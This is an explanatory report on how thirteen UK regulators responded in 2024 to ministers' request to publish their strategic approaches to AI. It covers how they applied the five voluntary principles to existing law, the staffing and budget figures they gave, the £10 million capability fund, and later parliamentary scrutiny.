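# UK regulators' 2024 strategic approaches to AI

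## What ministers asked for and what DSIT collected

In February 2024 British ministers wrote to a group of regulators asking each to publish an account of how it was dealing with artificial intelligence (AI). Thirteen regulators responded that spring, including the central bank, the data protection authority, the nuclear safety regulator and the body that oversees school exams in England. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AI policy, collected the responses on one web page on 1 May 2024. The documents have different titles, but each is the kind of "update" ministers had asked for.

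Britain had no general AI law and no AI regulator, so for most purposes AI regulation consisted of what these regulators did with their existing powers.

### Existing regulators and five principles

In March 2023, Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the policy to Parliament in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers wanted existing regulators to oversee AI because its risks depend on context. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis, and software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk even inside critical infrastructure. Ministers reasoned that the people best able to tell such cases apart already worked at the sector regulators. They thought a new cross-sector AI regulator would bring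 "complexity and confusion" and probably get in the way of existing ones, while new legal requirements on firms could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed.

The white paper is fairly open about a weakness in the plan. It gives the example of an invented company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which wants to set premiums with an algorithm and must work out alone how data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law each apply to the product. Other risks fall in gaps between regulators' remits. Road safety law relies on licensing human drivers, and no regulator could extend it to self-driving software without help.

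Five principles were supposed to hold this patchwork together. The UK government defined them roughly as follows:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life cycle, and the organisations behind them should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when, how and why an organisation uses an AI system, and should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that matches the risk.
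- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility from development to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm, even if they never used the system themselves.

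The principles are broad and can conflict. For example, a regulator may need to see people's sensitive personal data to judge whether an algorithm treats them fairly. Ministers left such conflicts to the regulators' judgement. They expected each regulator to apply the principles within its remit, issue guidance on how the principles fit existing law, work with other regulators where a firm answers to several, and monitor its own performance.

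Regulators had no legal duty to do any of this, and the fifth principle gave the public no new rights or routes to redress. The government expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Under such a duty, a regulator must be able to show that it took the principles into account, though it may still conclude that its sector needs no action. Ministers would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. Some regulators told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider how the principles applied. A statutory body can act only within the powers Parliament has given it, so this was a serious problem, and the voluntary start did not resolve it.

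### The package of February 2024

Ten months later, on 6 February 2024, ministers published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), their response to the consultation on the white paper. They kept the principles voluntary but promised to keep that decision under review. The review would draw on three things: the plans that regulators were about to publish, a review of gaps in regulators' powers, and the government's wider thinking about AI legislation, including possible binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Officially, then, the regulators' plans were to be used as evidence on whether regulators needed a legal duty.

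In the same document, the UK government acknowledged that some regulators had the right expertise while others were "less prepared". It offered £10 million for regulators' AI capability, meaning the staff, skills, budget and tools they have for dealing with AI. The money was for research and practical tools, and officials were to decide in the following months where it would be most useful. The government planned to set up a steering committee of government and regulator representatives by spring 2024. It was also funding a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, for firms whose products fall under several regulators. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators coordinate, would run the hub and open it for applications in the spring.

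The remaining support was written guidance, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), which the UK government published the same day. It was the first of three planned phases. DSIT aimed to issue the second, more detailed phase by summer 2024 and gave no date for the third, which would involve identifying areas where regulators could produce joint tools and guidance. The guidance described the principles as "voluntary" and left their use to each regulator's discretion. Parts of it might not apply to technology-agnostic regulators, whose rules govern conduct or outcomes whatever technology a firm uses, if those regulators judged that their existing rules covered AI adequately.

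Most of the guidance consists of technical standards a regulator might cite and questions for it to ask itself, such as how it would describe a fair outcome of AI use in its field. On accountability, the UK government acknowledged that some sector regulators can place legal responsibility only on the firms that deploy AI, and have to rely on non-statutory measures to influence its developers. DSIT promised more on this in later phases.

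In *Initial guidance on pro-innovation AI regulation*, the legal academic Albert Sanchez-Graells found the package confused. He questioned why regulators had until 30 April to publish their approaches if the principles were voluntary and the government would "not rush to legislate". The tension is real, although the April request was not binding either. The deadline added publicity, because anyone could see if a regulator ignored a published letter. His other main complaint, that the government's document is largely guidance on how to write guidance and barely interprets the principles, is harder to answer. Contestability and redress gets the least attention, as the only one of the five principles without a list of technical standards. Each regulator would have to decide for itself what the principles meant in practice.

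### The letters and their annex

DSIT published the ministers' letters on 15 February on a page titled *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* (2024). It described the recipients as an "initial set" and encouraged all other regulators to consider publishing updates too. Donelan alone signed the letter to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and signed other letters jointly with the minister responsible for the field.

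All the recipients had the same deadline, 30 April. The letters to Ofcom, to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and to the Legal Services Board (LSB) also have the same annex in all but a few words. It suggests eight topics:

1. How AI falls within the regulator's remit, and which legislation gives it its powers.
2. The steps it is already taking on the five principles, with concrete examples where possible.
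3. The guidance it has issued or plans to issue on how the principles interact with existing law.
4. Its work to understand, assess and manage AI risks, from bias and discrimination to cyber security, privacy and deliberate misuse.
5. Where its responsibilities overlap with those of other regulators, and how it means to use support and enforcement against the risks it has assessed.
6. What it has done with other regulators about problems that cross their boundaries.
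7. Its present capability compared with what it needs, if possible in numbers: people working partly or fully on AI, the budget for AI, and the particular skills it requires.
8. Its plans for the next twelve months, including how it will close any gaps in capability.

The seventh topic is by far the most demanding. Regulators could answer several of the others from documents they had already published, and ministers said they were happy for them to "signpost pre-existing material". But few regulators are likely to have already published a count of their AI staff, let alone an estimate of the shortfall. Ministers also did not explain how to count someone who spends one day a week on AI, so even willing regulators might produce figures that could not be added together.

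On the fourth topic, risk, regulators' work was to draw "in due course" on a central government assessment of AI risks. DSIT had recruited a team for this assessment but had not yet consulted on its risk register, so regulators would have to do their own work first.

The list in the annex was optional. Ministers told each regulator that, as an independent body, it was best placed to decide the "form and substance" of its update. The consultation response also contained a shorter version of the request, with four items: steps in line with the white paper, risks, capability and the year ahead. The annex is still the fullest record of what the government wanted to know, so it is a fair standard for assessing the updates, though a regulator that left out a topic broke no instruction.

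The letters themselves were not identical. Donelan (2024), in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, dated 1 February, described the framework as "non-statutory for the time being" and warned that it might become necessary to put regulators under a duty to have due regard to the principles. Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, used the same phrase to the CMA on 14 February and left the warning out. (Kemi Badenoch was the Business and Trade Secretary.)

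There is little evidence of a change of policy here. The consultation response appeared between the two dates and kept the duty open as an option. Donelan and Chalk (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and MoJ Secretaries of State*, gave the LSB the same warning as Ofcom on 1 February. They also wrote that the white paper had come out "earlier this year", which was no longer true in 2024 and suggests that officials had drafted the common text some months before. The CMA's letter may be a later revision of that text.

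Donelan and Badenoch observed that the annex concentrated on risks, and asked the CMA to report the opportunities it saw in AI too, including using AI in its own work and helping the markets it oversees use it. By contrast, Donelan had mentioned opportunities to Ofcom only in general terms.

### Thirteen updates

Ofcom (2024) published first, on 26 March, five weeks before the deadline. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England followed on 22 April. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, announced its update in a speech to an industry conference, according to techUK's *The Financial Conduct Authority announces its approach to regulating AI*. The Bank's *The Bank and the PRA’s response to DSIT/HMT* (2024) is a joint reply with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, so DSIT's list has no separate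 entry for the PRA. The Bank and the PRA addressed the reply to Donelan and to Bim Afolami, the Treasury minister for the City, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA and BoE set out strategic approach to AI* (2024).

The exams regulator, Ofqual, published on 24 April, by the account in Burges Salmon's *OFCOM’s Approach to AI*. The CMA (2024) published on 29 April. On the last permitted day, 30 April, came the ICO's *Regulating AI* (2024), from the data protection regulator, and the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), from the medicines and devices regulator. DSIT's page went up the next day with thirteen names:

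| Regulator | Field | Update published (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, with the PRA | Financial stability; soundness of banks and insurers | 22 April |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection | 29 April |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Equality and human rights | By 1 May |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Conduct of financial firms | 22 April |
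| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Workplace safety | By 1 May |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data protection | 30 April |
| Legal Services Board (LSB) | Oversight of legal services regulation | By 1 May |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medicines and medical devices | 30 April |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Nuclear safety and security | By 1 May |
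| Ofsted | Schools and children's services | By 1 May |
| Ofcom | Communications and online safety | 26 March |
| Ofgem | Gas and electricity | By 1 May |
| Ofqual | Qualifications and exams | 24 April |

The list of thirteen omits two regulators whose work on AI is mentioned in the government's own papers. In the consultation response, ministers had named the Civil Aviation Authority as one of the regulators working on an AI strategy. The initial guidance cites a report on machine learning in diagnosis from the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England.

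On its 1 May page, *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024), DSIT thanked the regulators for their promptness and called transparency about risks, capability and plans critical to confidence in the British approach. It again listed the £10 million, the guidance, the steering committee and the advice hub as its own contributions. It said the updates would inform its approach to AI and that it would review them as part of wider work to keep the framework "effective, proportionate, and pro-innovation". It set no date for that review and no test for an adequate update. The page also does not mention a legal duty on regulators, although in February ministers had tied the review to the decision on whether to introduce one.

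## How the regulators applied the five principles to existing law

The regulators that gave the most legal detail went through the government's five principles and listed existing rules under each. They listed many rules under safety and accountability, but far fewer under transparency and contestability.

The regulators started from very different powers and laws. The FCA has a rulebook covering how financial firms treat customers and run themselves. The Bank, through the PRA, supervises the soundness of around 1,330 banks, insurers and other firms. The ICO enforces data protection law in every sector. According to a law firm's summary on LexBlog, the ICO stressed that this law is risk-based, so organisations must reduce and manage AI risks but need not eliminate them. The MHRA relies on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover software with a medical purpose, including AI. Ofcom's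 main powers come from the Online Safety Act 2023, the Communications Act 2003 and the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021.

### Safety and accountability

On safety, the most concrete part of the FCA's *AI Update* concerns operational resilience. Firms must keep disruption to their important services within set limits, even in "severe but plausible" scenarios. This requirement also applies to any AI that supports those services. The FCA and the Bank also cited a planned regime for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regime could cover an AI company that many banks depend on, but only if the Treasury designated that company.

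Woods and Breeden (2024), the deputy governors who signed the Bank's reply, hold firms responsible for managing their suppliers. A bank that buys an off-the-shelf model must identify and manage the risks in it, including those in samples of its training data. Firms that trade by algorithm must already build in a "kill switch".

Under the online safety rules that Ofcom enforces, online services must assess the risk that users will come across illegal or harmful content, including through AI systems that recommend posts or videos, and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom can also instruct telecoms companies to block numbers used for fraud, whether or not the scammer used AI to imitate someone's voice.

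The MHRA disclosed that many AI products are in the lowest risk class under the 2002 regulations, so manufacturers can sell them without an independent assessment. It planned to move many of them into higher classes under new regulations. The MHRA also said that the current regulations "map well" to the five principles, but even if they do, that gives limited assurance about products that don't need an independent assessment.

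Financial regulation is strongest on accountability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named individuals are responsible for parts of a firm's business, including any use of AI in those parts. If the firm breaks a rule and the responsible manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can take action against that manager personally.

The regime is weaker for smaller firms. Banks, insurers and the larger firms that only the FCA regulates must make a senior manager responsible for each area of the business. Smaller firms don't have to, although their senior managers must still take reasonable steps to control whatever they are responsible for.

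### Transparency and fairness

The FCA admitted that its framework "does not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI systems". It relied instead on the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale. Under the Duty, firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, help retail customers pursue their financial objectives, and give them the information they need to make decisions.

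These rules are mainly about helping customers understand financial products, and they do not clearly require a firm to explain how a model reached its result. For that, both the FCA and the Bank relied on data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions. This law, which the ICO enforces, provides the clearest right to an explanation in finance.

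The Bank contributed its model risk management principles, which were due to take effect in May 2024. Under these principles, a model that is hard to explain counts as more complex and therefore needs more checking and oversight. But the Bank does not require banks to make their machine-learning models more explainable. It lets them define explainability themselves, so a definition that satisfies a bank's risk team could be useless to a customer. Woods and Breeden also acknowledged that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "challenge the concepts of explainability and transparency".

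The model-risk principles covered only the 23 banks and building societies with approval to use internal models. The Bank pointed out that these firms make up a large part of the banking sector, which is fair, since the biggest banks matter most for financial stability. But insurers and most smaller banks were not covered, and the Bank would only consider "at a later stage" whether to extend the principles to them.

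On fairness, the FCA warned that a firm "might not be acting in good faith" if its AI embeds or amplifies bias, leaving some groups worse off, unless it can justify the difference objectively. The Bank considered fairness more relevant to the FCA, but where it matters for a bank's soundness, the Bank expects firms to define fairness for themselves and justify their definition.

The MHRA took bias seriously, citing an independent review by Dame Margaret Whitehead which warned that AI in medical devices could harm women, ethnic minorities and disadvantaged groups. But its response was fairly soft, encouraging manufacturers to consult an international technical report on bias and guidance from an international forum of device regulators.

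### Contestability and redress

The FCA had the best answer on contestability and redress, and it required no special rule for AI. Firms must handle complaints fairly and promptly, including complaints about AI decisions to provide or refuse a financial service. A customer who is unhappy with the result can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and it can award redress.

The Bank of England had "not taken action" on the contestability and redress principle and assigned it to consumer-facing regulators. That makes sense for retail customers, but it is less convincing for the payment systems and clearing houses the Bank also supervises, because firms that use them might also want to contest an automated decision.

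Other regulators mainly offered ways to report problems rather than ways to seek redress. Anyone can tell the MHRA about a problem with a device through its Yellow Card scheme, and Ofcom wants people to be able to report harmful content easily. Both help spot patterns of harm, but a Yellow Card report doesn't let a patient challenge a particular diagnosis.

### The CMA's own principles

The CMA enforces competition law, mainly the Competition Act 1998 and the Enterprise Act 2002, and consumer protection law. It did not go through the government's principles one by one. The CMA had drawn up principles of its own for foundation models, large AI models trained on vast data on which many different products are built. It first proposed these in September 2023 and revised them in April 2024. There are six:

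- Access: developers can get the data, computing power, expertise and funding they need without undue restrictions.
- Diversity: businesses and consumers have a variety of models to choose from, both open and closed.
- Choice: they can decide how to use models, switch between services and take their data with them.
- Fair dealing: firms do not behave anti-competitively, for example by favouring their own products or forcing customers to buy two together.
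- Transparency: people and businesses have the right information about the models' risks and limitations.
- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for what the models produce and for the parts of the supply chain they control.

The CMA intended its own AI principles to complement the government's five. Two of them, transparency and accountability, clearly overlap with the government's list. Access, diversity and choice concern the structure of the market, which the government's principles barely address. But the CMA has no separate principle for safety or redress, and its "fair dealing" principle is about competition, so a firm could satisfy it and still have a model that discriminates.

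The CMA's six principles are not binding. The CMA "urged" firms to follow them, but it could compel anyone only under competition and consumer law. The principles apply along the whole supply chain, including to the companies that build the models, which some sector regulators cannot hold legally responsible.

### The other seven regulators

Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a law firm's briefing, noted "wide variation" in how engaged the regulators were. The remaining seven also work under very different laws:

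- The EHRC relies on the Equality Act 2010 and the Human Rights Act 1998. Smulian, in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*, reported its complaint that the five principles "lacked sufficient emphasis on equality and human rights".
- The HSE relies mostly on the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, which sets goals without prescribing how to meet them. On its current AI page, HSE tells employers to carry out a risk assessment for any AI that affects health and safety at work.
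- The ONR enforces the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which nuclear sites need a licence, and has wider powers under the Energy Act 2013. It considered itself well aligned with the principles, according to LexBlog, but had still commissioned research into whether its approach suited AI.
- Ofgem regulates energy companies through licences under the Gas Act 1986 and the Electricity Act 1989. It was still consulting on AI guidance, and one of its open questions was who should be liable along the AI supply chain.
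- The LSB has its powers from the Legal Services Act 2007. It oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, so it can influence a law firm's use of AI only indirectly.
- Ofsted inspects schools under the Education Act 2005 and children's social care under separate legislation. It inspects the school or service, not the company that sold it the software.
- Ofqual sets conditions for exam boards under the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009.

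### An illustration: a refused loan

In a hypothetical case, Priya applies to a large bank for a loan. The bank's model rejects her application without any staff review, and the bank tells her only that she did not meet its criteria.

Priya's most practical route is to complain to the bank under the FCA's rules, and then to the Ombudsman. The Consumer Duty may also help her, since the FCA has told firms that it does not want them to reduce access to appropriate products. But the FCA accepts that some customers will do worse than others when firms use AI to assess risk, and that some might be shut out of the market. Priya can't tell from one refusal whether she is a bad credit risk or the model is biased.

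The Bank of England gives the loan applicant nothing she can use directly. If her lender is one of the 23 firms, it must list the model in an inventory, check it and make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk, which may make a bad model less likely. She would not have even this indirect protection if she had applied to a small bank outside the 23.

When the regulators wrote their updates, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There were exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract, but people could still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

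The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations now have much more freedom to make solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. For Priya the change is probably small, because a lender could often have used the contract exception before. The safeguards apply only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", so she would not have them if a loan officer had properly reviewed her file and then followed the model's score.

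Under the Equality Act, which the EHRC oversees, the refusal may be unlawful if the model puts a group such as women or an ethnic minority at an unjustified disadvantage. To show that, Priya would need information about other applicants, which the bank holds. The EHRC can support individual cases, and it funded one by Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats driver, according to Slaughter and May's *Equality in AI*. The EHRC cannot support everyone, and it had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the five principles during its 2022–25 strategic plan.

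Krupiy (2024) argued in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010* that several of the Act's provisions contain assumptions that leave gaps in protection when AI makes decisions about people. If so, better EHRC guidance would not be enough, and Parliament would have to change the law.

According to LexBlog's summary, the regulators' approaches are similar enough that a firm can deal with the principles together, without separate actions for each regulator. That seems broadly right for the bank. But Priya still has to work out which complaint to take to the Ombudsman, which to the ICO and which to court, and nobody has to give her the evidence she would need to prove discrimination.

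### Is existing law enough?

The FCA defended relying on existing law by arguing that rules about outcomes adapt to new technology more easily than detailed, prescriptive ones, and that many risks of AI are not unique to AI. It also has a statutory duty to consider whether a burden on firms is proportionate to the expected benefits. The Bank made much the same argument, adding that technology-agnostic "does not mean technology-blind" and that it could issue guidance where firms struggled to apply existing rules.

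Both could cite support from their 2022 consultation on AI. Respondents generally favoured the technology-agnostic approach, and the Bank saw no "clear evidence" in their answers that AI needed its own framework. They also thought existing governance structures were sufficient when asked whether firms should have a dedicated senior manager for AI. The responses are useful evidence, but the firms that responded had an obvious interest in avoiding new obligations.

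Respondents wanted the regulators to clarify how existing guidance applied to AI in four areas: data management, model risk, governance, and operational resilience and third-party risks. The Bank agreed that there was a problem with data. Large banks faced around ten pieces of regulation that touched on data governance, with no overarching requirements.

The regulators showed fairly convincingly that existing rules apply to AI. Most of the criticism has been about whether firms can tell from those rules what to do.

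Samantha Paul, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, gave the FCA's update a C+. She thought it was a solid start but said it failed to explain how the government's principles translate into existing regulation (Law360, *UK FCA's soft-touch AI oversight*, 2024). That criticism is a bit harsh if taken literally, since the FCA went through all five principles and cited rules for each. But the FCA described the exercise as "high level", and it often named a rule without saying what a firm using AI must do to comply. For example, the update doesn't make clear whether the Consumer Duty requires a lender to tell an applicant that a model made the decision.

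Nearly two years later, MPs on the Treasury Committee made a broader version of the same criticism in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026 after an inquiry that began in February 2025. By then more than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait and see" approach.

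Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the MPs wanted new guidance from the FCA before 2027 on how its consumer protection rules cover AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. Both points concern the rules that the FCA had relied on most in 2024. The MPs also asked the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests for market shocks that AI might trigger.

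All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label and said existing frameworks already apply to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The FCA said its 2024 update was still the basis for its services for firms that want to experiment with AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank planned to build on its model-risk principles during 2026.

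The regulators had a point, because supervising firms under existing rules isn't the same as doing nothing. Their case was weaker on critical third parties. In 2024 the FCA and the Bank had presented the critical third parties regime as a possible answer to dependence on a few AI providers, but in April 2026 the Treasury was still gathering evidence for its first designations, which the Committee wanted by the end of the year.

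The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) on 6 July, with seven recommendations. Mills expected customers to hand more decisions to AI agents that can recommend products, start transactions and carry them out within agreed limits. In a survey of more than 5,000 consumers for the review, a fifth said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set.

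CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that Mills found the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI becomes more autonomous. The FCA did not respond with new AI rules. Its chair, Ashley Alder, defended its reliance on the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime, and the FCA promised a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

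Clarification would address much of Paul's criticism and some of the Committee's. It would do less to address Mills's first recommendation, to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that don't. The Consumer Duty binds firms inside that boundary. If a technology company outside it offers an AI agent that moves people's savings around, explaining the Duty more clearly won't make it apply to that company.

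## Staff, skills and coordination

Even where existing law clearly covers AI, a regulator can enforce it only if its staff can work out what a firm's system is doing. The ministers' annex therefore asked about capability as well as law. Five regulators gave staff numbers that look comparable at first sight:

| Regulator | Staff figures in the update | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, with the PRA | 82 data scientists in September 2023, and "a further 10" in the directorate that supervises payment systems and clearing houses | None in resources for regulating firms' use of AI |
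| CMA | Over 80 people in its data unit, about 70 in its digital markets unit, 9 outside advisers | About 200 people across the CMA working on digital markets |
| FCA | Over 75 data scientists recruited | No figure |
| MHRA | About 3 full-time equivalents on AI as a medical device, about 15 on its own use of AI | About 7.5 on AI as a medical device during 2024/25 |
| Ofcom | Over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them AI experts | No figure |

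### What the regulators counted

The Bank's figure is precise, but it is a poor measure of staffing for AI regulation. Of the 82 data scientists, 37 worked in the area that covers monetary policy and data analysis, and 30 in the PRA. The Bank uses AI to forecast economic growth, predict bank distress and extract economic signals from newspapers. The count may well include economists who use machine learning to improve growth forecasts, but it leaves out lawyers who work on how the senior managers' rules apply to AI. It is also unclear whether the "further 10" are included in the 82 or additional to it.

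Woods and Breeden wrote that total AI resourcing would be "challenging to precisely capture", because the work draws on staff from across the Bank. For example, around 40 people supported the 2022 discussion paper on AI, including banking and insurance supervisors, data specialists and lawyers, and few of them would appear in a count of data scientists.

The FCA reported how many data scientists it had recruited, not how many it employed in April 2024, and some may have left by then. Their work extends well beyond supervising firms' AI and includes building tools that find scam websites and test whether firms' systems catch customers under sanctions.

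The CMA's staffing figures cover whole units, not just staff who work on AI. Its data unit includes behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists as well as data scientists and engineers, and the CMA said only that "a number of colleagues" there had expertise relevant to AI. The digital markets unit was preparing for new powers over the largest technology firms, under a bill that Parliament had not yet passed. AI matters to that work but is only part of it, so the planned 200 people should not all be counted as AI staff.

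Ofcom came closer to counting people who know about AI. Some of its 60 experts had built AI tools, including software that estimates a person's age from an image and an application that adds invisible watermarks to images. But Ofcom didn't define an AI expert or say what share of their time the 60 spent on regulation.

Only the MHRA separated regulating other people's AI from using AI itself. It had three full-time equivalents (a measure that counts two half-time staff as one) working on AI as a medical device and about 15 working on the agency's own use of AI, such as checking applications for medicines licences or processing reports of side effects. Most of the second group did this work alongside other duties.

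That ratio is less worrying than it sounds, because automating routine checks could free expert assessors for harder cases. The small number is still a concern because the MHRA was planning to move many AI products into higher risk classes, which would mean more scrutiny of each, and had several pieces of new guidance to write.

The Bank's headline staff figure is far higher than the MHRA's, partly because it had more staff working on AI and partly because it counted them more broadly. If the MHRA had counted as broadly, it could have reported at least 18 people.

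### Needs and budgets

None of the five regulators gave a number in answer to the annex's harder question, which was how their capability compared with their needs. The MHRA came closest. It forecast 7.5 posts, but didn't estimate how many it needed or explain why 7.5 would be enough.

The FCA noted that ministers had encouraged it to describe its capability "as compared with our assessment of what is required". It described the data and technology division it had created in 2021, the skills it had hired and its testing services for firms, but gave no such assessment. Ofcom wrote that it continually reviews its capabilities to make sure it has the expertise it needs, but neither regulator's answer would help officials decide where to direct funding.

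The Bank expected no change "at this stage" in resources for regulating firms' AI, though it would move analysts and supervisors around if developments required it. It planned to spread knowledge among its staff, and its supervisors take a mandatory course on the basics of technologies such as AI. This makes sense for a regulator whose rules don't single out AI, since supervisors who already know a firm are well placed to ask about its models. However, a course on the basics may not prepare them to challenge the firm's own specialists.

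The Bank, the CMA, the FCA and Ofcom did not state a budget for AI. The MHRA gave no total in either of its two sections headed "Resources and budgets allocated to this work". It did disclose that it funded two of its posts on AI devices from £10 million it had received in the 2023 Budget. That grant is different from DSIT's £10 million for regulators in general, which ministers announced a year later. The Department of Health and Social Care was separately funding the AI Airlock, in which the MHRA and manufacturers test ways to regulate new kinds of AI device.

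The missing budgets are partly excusable. Ministers had asked for numbers only where possible, and a regulator that spreads AI work across its staff may have no separate budget for it. But without them, DSIT had little basis for working out how much its fund would cover.

Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, spoke more frankly to MPs than Ofcom did in its update. She said the Treasury had held Ofcom to a flat cash budget for many years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. Her evidence appears in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, four weeks after DSIT put the updates online.

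### The £10 million

When ministers announced a £10 million fund for regulators' AI capabilities, they had already been criticised for being "too slow" to equip regulators, as Tarran (2024) noted that week in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*. The fund was less than a tenth of the package of more than £100 million for regulators and AI research announced in the government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*.

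After reading the updates, the technology trade association techUK thought the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom had produced the most comprehensive plans and had the resources to carry them out. But it saw a "desperate need" for more resources at the EHRC and the MHRA. It thought even 7.5 staff at the MHRA were highly unlikely to keep up with the growing number of companies that want to sell AI for health and care. The association also reported that the EHRC had made clear that it lacked the capacity to meet the new regulatory demands on it.

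techUK's members would benefit from a faster medical regulator, so it isn't a neutral judge. However, its argument about the MHRA rests on the agency's own numbers, and the EHRC had made the complaint itself. techUK also made a useful distinction about the fund. The £10 million would help with discrete projects, but it didn't raise regulators' general funding. A regulator can use a grant to build a testing tool, but it needs a permanent budget to keep the people who run it.

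The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" and summed up the challenge of AI for regulators in one word, "capacity". It also had evidence from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics and had heard from some regulators that tight finances limited how quickly and widely they could deal with AI. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee had found that some regulators seemed to lack the resources for their existing functions, even without the added work of AI.

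The MPs illustrated the shortfall by dividing the money equally among 14 regulators. Each share equalled about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. (DSIT's page listed 13 regulators. techUK noted that the Office for Product Safety and Standards had yet to publish a plan, which may explain the difference.) The committee's chairman, Greg Clark, also described regulators as under-resourced compared with AI developers, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024).

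This comparison is not very informative, because a regulator doesn't need to match the revenue of the companies it oversees. An equal split among 14 regulators would give each about £714,000, enough to employ seven specialists for a year if each costs £100,000 with overheads. Seven more people would have more than tripled the MHRA's team on AI devices but made little difference to the CMA. An equal split would therefore have been a poor use of the money, but the fund could have done some good if DSIT had concentrated it on the weakest regulators.

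When DSIT listed the £10 million again on 1 May, it didn't name the recipients or say how much each would get. The regulators' updates could have helped it decide how to allocate the money, but most of those that gave figures didn't identify a shortage the money could fill.

The committee wanted the next government to give regulators more money, in an amount agreed with them, and to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry. It didn't specify which companies would pay. A levy would work differently for each regulator. The FCA already gets all its funding from the firms it regulates. Ofcom charges fees too, but the Treasury caps its total spending, so a levy would help it only if the Treasury raised the cap. The ICO combines fees with a government grant.

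The ministers' reply, which came after Labour had won the general election, appeared on 10 January 2025 as the Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, ministers said they were "committed to ensuring that regulators have the right expertise and resources" and promised funding to boost regulators' AI capabilities. His summary includes no amount and no response on the levy, and does not make clear whether the funding was new or the £10 million from the year before.

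The government also planned to help regulators write guidance for their sectors, partly through the new Regulatory Innovation Office, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). This support could save regulators some work, but it doesn't fund more investigators.

### Working together

techUK suggested that regulators pool their scarce experts and their computing capacity, which would suit the smaller regulators best. A specialist in testing models for bias could work for the EHRC and then for Ofqual, though someone at each regulator would still have to know how the results affect the way it applies its own law.

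The regulators already worked together in several ways, mostly through the DRCF. Its four members were studying how to audit algorithms, what fairness means in automated decisions, and how far consumers understand and trust generative AI. The DRCF also held a quarterly roundtable with 11 non-member regulators. The Bank attended, and planned to join some of the DRCF's AI projects in 2024, such as research on how different sectors were adopting generative AI. The Bank also belonged to the ICO's AI and Regulators Working Group and to a forum for regulators on technical standards, run by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

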